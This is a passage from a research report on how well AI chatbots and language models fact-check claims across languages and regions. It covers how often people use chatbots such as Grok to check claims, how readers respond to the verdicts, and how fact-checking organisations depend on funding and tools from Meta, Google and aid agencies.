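Most people will ask a chatbot whether something is true in their own words and get back a few sentences. To test this kind of use, Qazi and colleagues gave nine models 5,000 claims in 47 languages that 174 fact-checking organisations had rated. Eight of the models answered everyday questions, such as "Is this true?", in the language of the claim. All nine received a set of professional instructions in English. Annotators sorted the replies to the everyday questions into "true", "false" and "other", which covered refusals and hedged answers such as "probably false".

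Three measures describe the results:

- selective accuracy = correct verdicts ÷ all definite verdicts
- certainty rate = definite verdicts ÷ all claims
- abstention-friendly accuracy = (correct verdicts + "other" replies) ÷ all claims

Smaller models gave definite verdicts more often but were also wrong more often. Llama-2 7B gave a definite verdict on up to 88 per cent of claims, and about 60 per cent of those verdicts were correct. Up to 89 per cent of GPT-4o's definite verdicts were correct, but the share of claims on which it gave one could fall below 40 per cent. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasoned before answering, came closest to combining accuracy with frequent verdicts. It gave a definite verdict on 72 per cent of claims, and 84 per cent of those verdicts were correct.

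| Out of 100 claims | Right | Wrong | No definite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 53 | 35 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 4 | 60 |
| o1-preview | 60 | 12 | 28 |

The first two rows are approximate because they combine figures that may come from different wordings of the question. They still show why one score is not enough. Llama-2 gave more right answers than GPT-4o, but also about eight times as many wrong ones. A model that guessed on every claim would get about 50 right.

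Qazi and colleagues compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of less skilled people to overrate their ability. The comparison is loose because they measure confidence only by how often a model gives a definite answer. A large model that wrote "this is probably false" about a false claim counted as uncertain, although a reader would have learned something useful. The practical concern, that organisations with the least money had the strongest reason to choose the models that made the most mistakes, is better supported. At November 2024 prices, checking 1,000 claims cost less than $0.10 with the smallest models, $2.22 with GPT-4o and $88.75 with o1-preview.

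The study has enough claims to compare only four languages, because the other 43 share about 1,570 claims, an average of fewer than 40 each. On average, models were less accurate in Portuguese and Hindi than in English, by up to 4.3 per cent, and they gave fewer definite verdicts in all three non-English languages compared. GPT-4 gave definite verdicts on only 27 per cent of the Portuguese claims, but 81 per cent of those verdicts were right. Llama-2 7B gave definite verdicts on 82 per cent and was right on 63 per cent.

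Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, ran a larger test, with 61,514 claims in 30 languages and five models. Their instructions told the models to answer "no verdict" if they could not reach one. GPT-4o did so for 43 per cent of the claims. Its reported accuracy of 73.3 per cent must therefore cover only the claims it answered. Assuming that the same holds for the other models, the results per 100 claims were:

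| Model | Accuracy when it answered | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 42 | 15 | 43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.4% | 58 | 25 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 57 | 32 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6% | 41 | 34 | 26 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.4% | 34 | 30 | 37 |

GPT-4o was the most accurate on the claims it judged, but it refused nearly half of the requests and so gave fewer correct verdicts than GPT-3.5 or the smaller Llama. Saju and colleagues treat these refusals as a serious limitation. I agree in the case of a busy newsroom, where people would still have to handle the refused requests. A refusal does residents less harm than a wrong answer, but residents of a place without local reporters or fact-checkers may have nobody else to ask.

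GPT-3.5's error rate was 49.9 per cent in Serbian, 46 per cent in Arabic and 41.9 per cent in Polish, but 17.1 per cent in German and 12.5 per cent in Dutch. The claims differed between languages, though, and fact-checkers in one country may choose harder ones than those in another. Saju and colleagues partly corrected for this with a regression that included each claim's type, age and rating. The odds of a correct verdict in Arabic were still 0.43 times those in English. For example, if a model judged 75 per cent of English claims correctly (odds of 3 to 1), its odds on a similar set of Arabic claims would be 1.29 to 1, or about 56 per cent correct.

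All five models that Saju and colleagues tested did worse on claims worded as facts than on claims worded as opinions. GPT-4o scored 64.8 per cent on factual claims and 78.8 per cent on opinions. Most models also did better on claims published after their training data ended, which they could hardly have memorised. Saju and colleagues suspect that the models judge partly by tone and plausibility. Park and colleagues suspect something similar, because the models they tested often rejected plausible falsehoods more reliably than absurd ones. A model that judged the invented message about poison and two dead children by its tone and plausibility would probably call it a hoax and miss the real fault behind it.

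### Verdicts in African languages

AfrIFact, the test by Azime and colleagues whose search results were discussed earlier, also measures how accurately models reach verdicts in ten African languages. Each model receives a claim and the relevant document, then decides whether the document supports the claim, refutes it or does not contain enough information. Random guessing would be right about 33 per cent of the time. Because the model is given the right document, a low score cannot result from a failed search.

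Translators worked from English, so the health claims are the same in every language. The culture and news claims come from local sources and differ by language. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested.

| Language | Health claims (identical) | Culture and news claims (local) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.3% | 97.5% |
| Amharic | 87.0% | 84.0% |
| Swahili | 84.8% | 71.2% |
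| Hausa | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| Zulu | 80.7% | 69.2% |
| Twi | 79.2% | 91.5% |
| Wolof | 77.4% | 70.6% |
| Average of ten African languages | 82.5% | 79.6% |

On the identical claims, GPT-5.2 lost about 6 points on average and 11 in Wolof, which has the least digital text of the ten languages. This loss is much smaller than the loss in searching. On the local claims the gap is 18 points, but it does not follow the amount of text. Results were far better in Twi than in Swahili, although Swahili has nearly a hundred times as much text in a large web collection. The Swahili claims may simply have been harder, so the 18 points should not be attributed to language alone.

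The researchers also tried giving models the sentences that contain the answer along with the whole document. This raised GPT-5.2's African average from 79.6 to 81.9 per cent on local claims, but lowered it from 82.5 to 78.6 per cent on health claims. Its English score on health claims also fell, from 88.3 to 83.2 per cent. The researchers found that the extra sentences made models more cautious. On health claims, the models wrongly accepted fewer claims but answered "not enough information" more often. Selecting evidence for a strong model that already has the document may therefore not help.

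Open models did much worse, partly because some did not follow the task. AfriqueQwen-14B, a model adapted for African languages, scored about 33 per cent on health claims in every language, including English. This is chance level, so the result showed no language gap. With the marked sentences and three worked examples in the prompt, the model reached 92.3 per cent in English and averaged 77.3 per cent in the African languages, a gap of 15 points. The examples apparently showed it how to express judgements it could already make. Its earlier failure therefore resembles the failure of expression in Ahmad and colleagues' study, although nobody examined the model's activations here.

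The three examples also worked better than further training. The researchers trained the same model on about 2,300 claims, and the best version averaged 60.0 per cent on African-language health claims with the marked sentences. They did not tune the training settings, so a more careful attempt might do better. A newsroom can write three examples in an afternoon, so it makes sense to try that before paying for training.

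Results from general language tests point the same way. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) did not test fact-checking itself, but it covers a similar task, natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-4.1 scored 88.5 per cent in English and averaged 67.5 per cent across 14 African languages, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.0 and 66.5 per cent. On questions that test knowledge, GPT-4.1 fell from 71.4 to 60.2 per cent and Gemini from 80.8 to 57.8 per cent.

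### Whether larger and newer models close the gap

In languages with plenty of text, model size seems to help a great deal. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, the gap was 0.116 and 0.130 for the two smallest models and 0.027 or less for those with at least 24 billion parameters, apart from DeepSeek, whose figure is uncertain. Park and colleagues found a very large Korean gap in Llama 3.1 8B and almost none in Gemini 2.5 Flash. But larger models don't always do better, and Llama 3.1 70B did worse than the 8B version on Saju and colleagues' claims.

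Models have improved similarly in African languages, from a worse starting point. On the same health claims in AfrIFact, given the document with no sentences marked, Gemma-3-27B scored 79.5 per cent in English and averaged 60.7 per cent in the African languages, a gap of 19 points. GPT-5.2's gap was 6 points. Companies have since released stronger models, so the gap is probably even smaller now for the ten languages tested. These results don't cover languages with even less digital text than Wolof, where progress may be slower.

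Many communities, however, will not get the strongest model. A tool that runs cheaply, or offline on a phone, is likely to use a small model, and small models have the widest gaps between languages. Updates can also make a model worse. Mirza, Coelho and colleagues (2024) found in *Global-Liar* that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 judged claims less accurately than the March version. Organisations should retest a tool whenever the supplier changes the model.

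### A gap in language or in knowledge of a place

A model that fails on a Wolof speaker's question may be weak in Wolof, or it may know little about Senegal. These problems need different remedies, but most multilingual tests don't separate them, because claims in Wolof are usually about Senegal and claims in Polish about Poland.

Studies can separate the effect of a claim's language from that of its region by holding one fixed. Ahmad and colleagues kept the claims identical and changed the language. Mirza and colleagues kept the language fixed, giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 English statements from different regions of the world. The models did notably worse on statements from Africa and the Middle East. Translating a question into English would not close this gap, because the statements were already in English. The study by Coelho and colleagues, described in the previous section, found the same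 kind of gap between the Global North and South.

Qazi and colleagues compared the effects of language and region in one study. Accuracy on definite verdicts fell by up to 4.3 per cent from English to another major language. From claims about the Global North to claims about the Global South, it fell by 6.2 to 12.1 per cent for five of the models and by 3.9 per cent for GPT-4o, a drop that could be due to chance. The largest models also gave 22 to 28 per cent fewer definite verdicts on claims about the South than on claims about the North. The regional comparison did not hold language fixed, so language probably explains some of the regional difference. Still, for major languages, knowledge of the place seems to matter more than the language of the question. For low-resource languages, the evidence does not show which matters more.

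Someone assessing a particular community can separate the two with a small test. They write some claims about the district and some about general subjects such as health, each in both English and the local language, and count the correct verdicts. The results in the invented district might be as follows.

| Share judged correctly | Asked in English | Asked in the local language |
|---|---|---|
| General claims | 90% | 80% |
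| Claims about the district | 55% | 50% |

Asking in the local language instead of English lowers the score by 10 points on general claims and by 5 on claims about the district. Asking about the district instead of a general topic lowers it by 35 points in English and by 30 in the local language. A better translation step or a larger model might recover the loss from language, but the loss on district claims would remain until more written evidence about the district was online.

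## When readers ask a chatbot instead

Someone in the invented district who doubts the message about the reservoir can ask a chatbot instead of a fact-checker. The chatbot answers in seconds, at any hour, and usually in the language of the question. But no editor checks the answer first, so any mistake the model makes about the language or the district goes directly to the person deciding whether to drink the water.

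### How many people ask, and where

A minority of people get news from chatbots, but the number is rising quickly. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), part of a yearly survey of 48 markets by the Reuters Institute in Oxford, puts weekly use at 10 per cent, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. One per cent of respondents called AI their main source of news.

Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe, where people already get much of their news through platforms. In India the share was 18 per cent in 2025, according to ThePrint's *Indians biggest consumers of AI-generated news & most comfortable with it*. Several of these regions have few fact-checkers per person, but the survey can't show whether people are using chatbots to fill that gap. It is conducted online, and its Indian respondents are English speakers. Nineteen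 per cent of people who are extremely interested in news use chatbots for it, compared with 7 per cent of those who are not very interested. Use falls with age, from 17 per cent in the youngest group to 5 per cent in the oldest. The chapter does not break the figures down by income or language.

A third of the people who use chatbots for news, or roughly 3 per cent of everyone surveyed, ask them to judge whether a news source is reliable. Judging a source isn't quite the same as checking a claim. This use of chatbots ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, which score low on press freedom, and in Hungary and Romania, where fewer people trust the news. Perhaps people ask chatbots about sources when they doubt their own media, but four markets are weak evidence for that.

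Chatbot users are more likely than non-users to trust the news chatbots provide (44 per cent compared with 17 per cent). In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked about it, 9 per cent of people used chatbots for news and 4 per cent said they always or often clicked through to the original source. This suggests that around half of those who use chatbots for news do not regularly click through.

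Their questions also differ from the ones researchers use to test models. *What do people want to fact-check?* (2026) analysed close to 2,500 statements that 457 people submitted to an AI checker, with no limits on subject. Most were simple descriptive claims about the present, like the reservoir message. No evidence could settle about a quarter of them, so an honest system would often have to decline to give a verdict.

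### Asking Grok in public threads

On X, anyone can reply to a post, tag the chatbot Grok and ask whether the post is true. Grok answers in the same thread, where others can read it. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 such requests in English to Grok and a rival bot from Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6 per cent of everything users sent the two bots and mainly concerned politics, economics and current events.

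Readers have kept asking chatbots to check claims. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected a random tenth of the replies that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true" in January and February 2026. Their sample contained 47,899 replies, which implies about 240,000 a month for those few English phrases alone.

Both studies searched in English, but *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges in every language from March to May 2025. The table compares its figures with each language's share of the community notes in Stewart and colleagues' ten months of data.

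| Language | Share of messages to Grok | Share of community notes written |
|---|---|---|
| English | 48.9% | 61.7% |
| Spanish | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Hindi | 6.3% | 0.06% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 0.3% |

Hindi's share of the messages is about a hundred times its share of the notes. Many of the messages were jokes or general questions, and only 17.8 per cent asked Grok to verify something. If that share held in Hindi, the sample would include about 1,900 Hindi requests for a check in under three months. Volunteers wrote 391 Hindi notes in ten months. Whatever the quality of its answers, Grok is giving people who write in Hindi and Arabic responses that they rarely get from the notes scheme.

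The answers are fast, but few people see them. Grok's median reply took under three minutes and received 44 views, so most served mainly the person who asked. Users typically asked for verification about six hours after a post appeared, while the first published note, on posts that got one, took a median of 21 hours. But a note appears under the post for everyone, while readers have to find a Grok answer in the thread, so these answers add little to a community's coverage rate.

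Of the 29,294 top-level posts in Wack and Warren's sample, 84.4 per cent had no community note of any kind and 3.3 per cent had a published one, so for nearly all these posts Grok was the only one of the two systems to provide an answer.

### How often the answers hold up

Renault and colleagues compared the bots' ratings with those of professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 per cent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0 per cent of the time. In a later version of the study, which Wack and Warren summarise, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9 per cent of ratings for 188 posts, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 59.3 per cent. With 188 posts, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the difference between those two rates is too small to show that Grok-3 agreed with fact-checkers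 less often than they agreed with one another.

Such a low ceiling suggests that many of the posts were vague or partly true. It doesn't show that Grok is as reliable as a fact-checker on claims with a definite answer. Current versions probably do better on such claims than these rates imply, given how well Grok 4.3 did with web search in the test by Singh and colleagues.

Renault and colleagues found that the bots rated as true between 21 and 28 per cent of the posts that a community note had called misleading. Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6 per cent of the posts that both rated, and in 13.6 per cent of cases one rated the post true and the other rated it false.

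Readers often ask about claims that are accurate. Wack and Warren found that Grok called 51.4 per cent of posts true, among those it judged either true or false. The figure was 50.2 per cent when they used Perplexity's judgements on a sample as the reference. Fact-checkers publish mostly verdicts of "false", and X never displays a note that confirms a post, although volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in this sample. Confirming true claims may be the most distinctive thing a chatbot does for the public. Because so many of the claims people ask about are true, a model that leans towards "false" will mislead many of its users.

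The answers are hard to trace to sources. In the same sample, 30.4 per cent named a source or gave a link, 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Grok declined to judge only 2.1 per cent of the posts it answered on, and called another 20.0 per cent mixed. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43 per cent of claims in the test by Saju and colleagues, though the two rates are only loosely comparable because the claims and instructions differed. Still, a public bot that nearly always gives a verdict will do so on subjects it has little information about.

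Chatbots make mistakes about images and breaking news even in well-covered languages. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial in which it asked chatbots about false claims in circulation. Most of the models it asked described an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. Some chatbots gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact's article.

The same pattern appeared in Persian during the war that began in February 2026 with a US and Israeli attack on Iran. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and at other times cited Factnameh, the only IFCN signatory that works in Persian. ASL19 runs Factnameh, so it has an interest in this finding. Still, if one organisation supplies nearly all the fact-checks in a language, its closure would leave a chatbot with little to cite.

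### Whether readers judge better afterwards

An accurate answer helps readers, and a wrong one harms them, only if they believe it. In the best-known early experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed Americans political headlines with fact-checks written by ChatGPT. They found that the fact-checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

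*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, describes a study with 2,159 participants and 40 headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT 3.5 correctly identified 90 per cent of the false headlines. It mislabelled 20 per cent of the true ones and was unsure about 65 per cent, leaving 15 per cent that it confirmed. A reader who took this advice would have doubted a good deal of accurate news. That model is several generations old, and the result is better evidence about weak models than about chatbots in general.

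Later experiments found gains. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) found that people who received tailored replies from an AI bot moved their ratings of statements 0.35 points towards the truth, against 0.1 points in the control group. Renault and colleagues showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans and measured improvements about as large as those from professional fact-checks. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. A community that distrusts a chatbot's owner may therefore gain less from the same answer.

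*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful experiment for readers outside the United States and Europe. It involved about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore and used real photographs with false captions. One group talked to a chatbot that asked five rounds of questions about the picture, caption and source before giving a verdict. A second group read a written explanation, a third saw only links to sources, and a control group read unrelated news. About a week later, participants judged captions again without help.

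| Group | Telling true from false, immediately | Willingness to share false claims | Change after a week, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | +0.019 | −0.120 | +0.017 |
| Written explanation | +0.042 | −0.109 | −0.014 |
| Chatbot | +0.097 | −0.122 | −0.100 |

The first two columns show differences from the control group in standard deviations (Cohen's d). The third shows how the group's score on a five-point scale changed over the week, relative to the control group.

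Only the chatbot's immediate gain in judgement was statistically significant, and the effect was small, at 0.097. This means that a random person from the chatbot group would score higher than a random person from the control group about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. All three treatments, including a list of links and a chatbot conversation, made people less willing to share false claims by nearly the same amount.

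The chatbot's advantage was gone after a week. The immediate gain was about 0.07 points on the scale, and the later decline was 0.10. Jaidka and colleagues think people trusted the verdict without practising the method. In India, the decline also appeared on claims the chatbot had never discussed.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The pooled decline could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The strongest Indian result depends on which first-week score is used for comparison, and a test for differences between the countries found none. The safer conclusion is that one conversation doesn't teach people to check claims for themselves. It is still unclear whether it leaves them slightly worse off.

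Jaidka and colleagues also describe two related studies with similar findings. In one study of 894 people in the United States and India, those who received political information through a chatbot felt more confident and better informed than those who read the same content as a list, but were worse at recognising misinformation. In the other, 67 people used an AI to verify news for a month. Their accuracy rose while they had the AI, but four weeks after they lost access it was lower than when they started. By contrast, ordinary fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom produced improvements that researchers could still detect two weeks later.

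These results matter most to communities that might lose access to a tool, and less to people who will still have it. They also come from favourable conditions, since everyone in the main experiment's three treated groups saw the original caption and a link to the source. The experiment therefore measured what happens when a chatbot is right.

### Confident wording in different languages

A reader who has no second source must judge an answer by how it sounds. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested how well this works in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They gave three models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language, with instructions to include a phrase expressing confidence or uncertainty. People then rated the strength of GPT-4o's phrases, from "I think" to "I am 100% sure".

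GPT-4o's most confident answers were wrong 18 per cent of the time in Mandarin and 11 per cent in English, the lowest rate of the five languages. Its average was 15 per cent, against 39 and 49 per cent for two Llama models. GPT-4o also used confident wording in 80 per cent of its Mandarin answers and 42 per cent of its English ones. Together, these rates give about 144 confident wrong answers per 1,000 questions in Mandarin, roughly three times the 46 in English.

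The researchers then asked bilingual people to answer very hard geography questions. Each participant saw the start of an AI reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but the same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English equivalent, perhaps because polite Japanese uses such phrases anyway. The two differences cancelled out, so the extra hedging did not protect Japanese readers. Earlier work that Rathi and colleagues cite found that people rely even more on plain answers, which express neither doubt nor confidence, than on confident ones. Models seldom express either unless asked.

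All five languages have a great deal of digital text, and newer models make fewer mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured how speakers of Bambara or Wolof interpret a chatbot's "probably", so designers cannot assume that a translated warning will make local readers as careful as the English one makes its readers. Ahmad and colleagues add that the people whom a weak model fails tend to have the fewest alternatives, and that nothing in the answer reveals the failure.

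### Is a chatbot better than no checker?

For someone with no fact-checker, a chatbot should be compared with their own judgement and their neighbours'. Suppose a resident would be right about a share q of doubtful claims on her own, and the chatbot is right about a share a. If she adopts its verdict a share r of the time, whether or not it is correct, her accuracy changes by r × (a − q), so the chatbot helps only if it is right more often than she would be on her own.

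The table uses the invented district's scores for questions in the local language. It assumes that she is right 60 per cent of the time and follows half the verdicts.

| Type of claim | Resident alone | Chatbot | Change in her accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, such as health | 60% | 80% | +10 points |
| About the district | 60% | 50% | −5 points |

A person without access to a fact-checker has much to gain from asking a chatbot about general subjects, and the gain should grow as models improve. On local subjects, she may be worse off asking a chatbot instead of her neighbours, who have seen things that no website records. A chatbot could avoid this harm by declining to judge local claims, but Grok seldom declines, so users probably can't count on chatbots to do this.

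Accuracy also doesn't measure how serious each mistake is. If a chatbot is right nine times out of ten when it calls a rumour about water a hoax, a family that drinks the water on that advice accepts a one-in-ten chance that something is wrong with it. Fetching water elsewhere for a few days would only take some effort. For claims like this, the verdict should not change what a careful family does. They would do better to ask the chatbot how to make water safe, which thousands of documents explain.

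Mistakes are also harder to correct when nobody else sees them. A newspaper that gets a local story wrong will hear from readers who know better, but a private chatbot answer usually has only one reader. Fact-checkers can also see what is spreading from the messages people send to a tipline, but when people send the same messages to a chatbot, only the company that runs it has the record.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots draw people away from other kinds of checking. Indicator reported on a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project how active X's notes scheme would have been without it. Requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection in the three months after the launch, though this could also reflect other changes at X. Bobek and colleagues found no link between how often people asked Grok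 about a post and whether the post later got a note, but comparing individual posts would miss a decline across the whole scheme.

Such a loss matters less in places that never had a tipline or an active group of volunteers. On present evidence, those places have the most to gain from asking a chatbot general questions, but also the fewest people who would notice if it made a confident error about a local one. None of the experiments described here specifically recruited people from such places. Access is also uncertain. Wack and Warren note that X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high, which may well be when a frightening rumour is spreading.

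## Who the checkers depend on

When X limits Grok to paying subscribers, a resident can lose her only source of answers while a rumour is spreading. Fact-checking organisations face a similar risk from *provider dependence*, which is reliance on an outside funder, platform or AI company whose withdrawal would stop or degrade checking. They rely on outsiders for money, for access to posts and past fact-checks, and increasingly for the AI models in their tools. Google and Meta each supply more than one of these, so a single decision by either company can hurt a newsroom in several ways.

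### Where the money comes from

Grants supplied an average of 46.2 per cent of fact-checking organisations' revenue in 2025, according to the International Fact-Checking Network's survey. Meta's third-party fact-checking programme, which pays organisations to check posts on its platforms, supplied 34.3 per cent, down from 45.5 per cent a year earlier. The average share from TikTok's programme fell from 11.9 to 5.1 per cent, although slightly more organisations took part.

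These averages are probably too high. They add up to about 128 per cent across all sources of revenue, although each organisation's answers had to total 100, so each average may leave out organisations that gave no figure for that source. A separate question allows a rough check. Eighty-five organisations chose a range for Meta's share of their revenue, and the midpoints of those ranges average about 49 per cent, or about 30 per cent when spread over all 137 respondents.

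How much individual organisations depend on a single source of income matters more than the average. In the same survey, 56.9 per cent of organisations drew at least half their income from one source, and 34.3 per cent drew at least three quarters. Only 22.6 per cent called their finances sustainable. Another 8.8 per cent, about 12 organisations, said they were in crisis, for example because they had trouble meeting payroll or might close within six months.

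An assessor can estimate how long an organisation would survive without its largest funder:

months left = savings ÷ (monthly costs − monthly income from everyone else)

Suppose the fact-checking desk in the capital costs $5,000 a month to run, of which Meta pays $3,000 and others pay $2,000. If the desk has $6,000 in savings and Meta leaves, it runs out of money in two months. With $36,000, it would have a year to find another funder.

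Grants and platform money also overlap. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, an association of European checkers, traces some of the connections in *The Great Retreat* (2026). Google and YouTube had committed about $13.2 million to the Global Fact Check Fund, which the IFCN administers, but did not renew their support in 2025. Google will also not renew a €25 million commitment to a European fund for media literacy and fact-checking. An organisation that has both a grant from such a fund and a Meta contract may appear to have diversified its funding while still depending on two technology companies.

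Funders also influence which claims get checked. EFCSN objects that Meta does not let its partners check politicians under the programme. A partner can still check a politician's claim at its own expense, but an organisation that gets most of its income from Meta has little money for that.

### What happened when funders left

Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme in January 2025. In an open letter published by Factchequeado (2025), fact-checkers noted that Donald Trump had said the decision was "probably" a response to his threats against Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. If he was right, better fact-checking would not have saved their contracts. They also warned that Meta had similar programmes in more than 100 countries, including some at risk of mob violence or genocide.

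The number of American projects fell only from 65 to 61 during 2025, according to Ryan, and Meta was not the only cause. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after its chief writer, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout. But the remaining projects include some that have scaled back. The Dispatch, a conservative site that had promised to go on without Meta, has added only one piece to its fact-check section since October 2025, though its editor says some fact-checks have appeared elsewhere on the site without the label. Worldwide, 38.3 per cent of the organisations in the IFCN survey cut full-time staff in 2025, up from 14.9 per cent in 2024.

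Logically Facts, based in Ireland, closed. Ryan reports that it stopped publishing in 2025 after losing its revenue from Meta and TikTok. Having two platforms as customers did not save it, because both contracts depended on the industry's willingness to pay for fact-checking.

The Mongolian Fact-Checking Center lost funding from Meta, its main source of income. Its founder, Dulamkhorloo Baatar, also leads a journalism centre that relied on USAID, the foreign aid agency that the US government shut down. According to VERA Files, Baatar kept the fact-checking outlet running by working with government bodies and private companies. Its partners included the police, with whom it ran a successful campaign against scams. She said it was a huge challenge to do this while protecting the outlet's editorial independence. Any outlet that depends on the police would find it harder to check a claim about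 them.

The end of USAID reduced media spending most in Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to the International Fact-Checking Network. Several of these regions already have few checkers relative to their population. The survey does not separate USAID money from other grants, so the amount fact-checkers lost is unknown.

In October, the larger organisation Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had ended its support, which was worth more than £1 million the year before. Tobitt, in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss*, reports that the charity's total income in 2024 was £2.9 million and that Google's money included £443,482 for AI fact-checking software. Full Fact then cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff, according to Press Gazette. A new foundation grant has replaced part of the lost funding, and individual donations have risen steadily.

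The full effect of Google's withdrawal will not appear until Full Fact's 2026 accounts. Its 2025 income was £3,054,478, slightly more than in 2024, and still included £205,978 from a Google charitable fund. Individual donors gave £426,692, or 14 per cent of the total. A desk serving the invented district could hardly raise a similar share from 80,000 mostly poor residents.

A funding cut can also harm organisations that never dealt with the funder. In 2025, members of the Arab Fact-Checking Network lost access to Full Fact's tools because of such a cut.

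Many of Meta's programmes outside the United States were still operating in June 2026, Jacobson reported. In the European Union, partners' work led to labels on about 25 million pieces of content in the first half of 2025. Users cancelled between 53 and 66 per cent of attempts to share labelled content, depending on the member state, according to EFCSN. An organisation that loses its Meta contract therefore also loses a way to reach people just before they spread a claim.

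These programmes have no guaranteed future. Australia's AAP FactCheck has a contract that runs out at the end of 2026, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), and the Buenos Aires Times describes Meta's Latin American notes test as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there. European law gives checkers some leverage, because large platforms must reduce the risks their services create. But the commitments to work with fact-checkers are in a code that companies can leave in part, and YouTube, Google Search, Bing and LinkedIn withdrew from the code's fact-checking chapter in early 2025.

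### Losing sight of what circulates

Checkers also need to see what people are posting. For years many used CrowdTangle, a tool that tracked how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Meta closed it on 14 August 2024, saying it wanted to focus on the tool's replacement, the Meta Content Library, which it had designed to meet new rules on sharing data.

Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool* reports that tens of thousands of people had access to CrowdTangle, while only several hundred researchers were thought to have access to the library that replaced it. Journalists could apply only if they worked for a nonprofit newsroom or with a research institution. An advocate for researchers had heard anecdotal reports that searches that once returned hundreds of results now returned fewer than 50. An investigation described in CJR's *Meta is getting rid of CrowdTangle*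 found the library less transparent and accessible than CrowdTangle.

When CrowdTangle closed, Fortune's *Meta pulled its disinformation tracker from Facebook* (2024) reported that Meta's Content Library would be open to the company's fact-checking partners but not to for-profit media. For-profit media outlets make up 34.8 per cent of the organisations in the IFCN survey. If one of them loses its contract with Meta, it may also lose its best means of monitoring the platforms that 78.1 per cent of respondents named as a common source of false claims.

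EFCSN says the library has since improved, but still asks Meta to simplify access for checkers who are not partners. Neither tool covers private WhatsApp groups, so the change matters most to a checker following a rumour on a town's public Facebook page.

### The tag and the databases

ClaimReview, the tag mentioned earlier, is code that publishers add to a fact-check to identify the claim, the verdict and the checker. Google showed all three in search results, so a person searching for a rumour could read the verdict without opening the page. Google (2025) announced in June 2025 that it would stop doing this, along with similar displays for book sales and vehicle listings, because people did not commonly use them. It also said the change would not affect how pages rank or prevent the tags from being used outside its search engine.

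Fact-checkers had no warning. The charity Full Fact responded in *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) that people in the European Union had seen the displays 120 million times in six months of 2024. Both statements can be true, because the EU has about 450 million people. That is roughly one view for every four residents in half a year, so most people would rarely have seen a fact-check this way. The displays mattered to the few who searched for a particular rumour. Google has not published the data behind its decision.

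Ordinary search results can misstate a fact-check. The charity Full Fact corrected a claim that three million people attended a London rally, which police put at 110,000 to 150,000. Its article *Google Search is vandalising the internet* shows that Google's extract from the correction suggested a crowd of over a million and seemed to link the march to the Iraq war. In a wider review, Full Fact found extracts that suggested the opposite of its conclusion in about 10 to 15 per cent of searches on its recent fact-checks. A person who reads only the extract could believe the rumour. Full Fact was judging results about its own work, so a test by someone else would be stronger evidence.

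Google also controls one of the main ways to search the world's fact-checks. Anyone can look up tagged checks in its Fact Check Explorer. Software can run the same searches through an API, which requires a Google key and acceptance of Google's terms, according to Google's *Fact Check Tools API*. beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview* reports that Google will keep the Explorer running. TikTok has its own repository of checks, but EFCSN notes that fact-checkers cannot use it.

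Losing Google's Explorer would be inconvenient, but the archive could survive because the tags are on publishers' own websites, where a university could collect them again. Bill Adair, who directs the Duke Reporters' Lab and helped create ClaimReview, expects other products to use the data. The greater risks are that publishers will stop adding tags that no longer bring them visibility, and that closed organisations' checks will disappear with their websites. The 6 per cent fall in tagged articles that Ryan reported for early 2025 came before Google's announcement, so it had other causes. A further fall would do the most harm in smaller languages, many of which have only a few hundred checks for a matching tool to search.

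### Which models the tools run on

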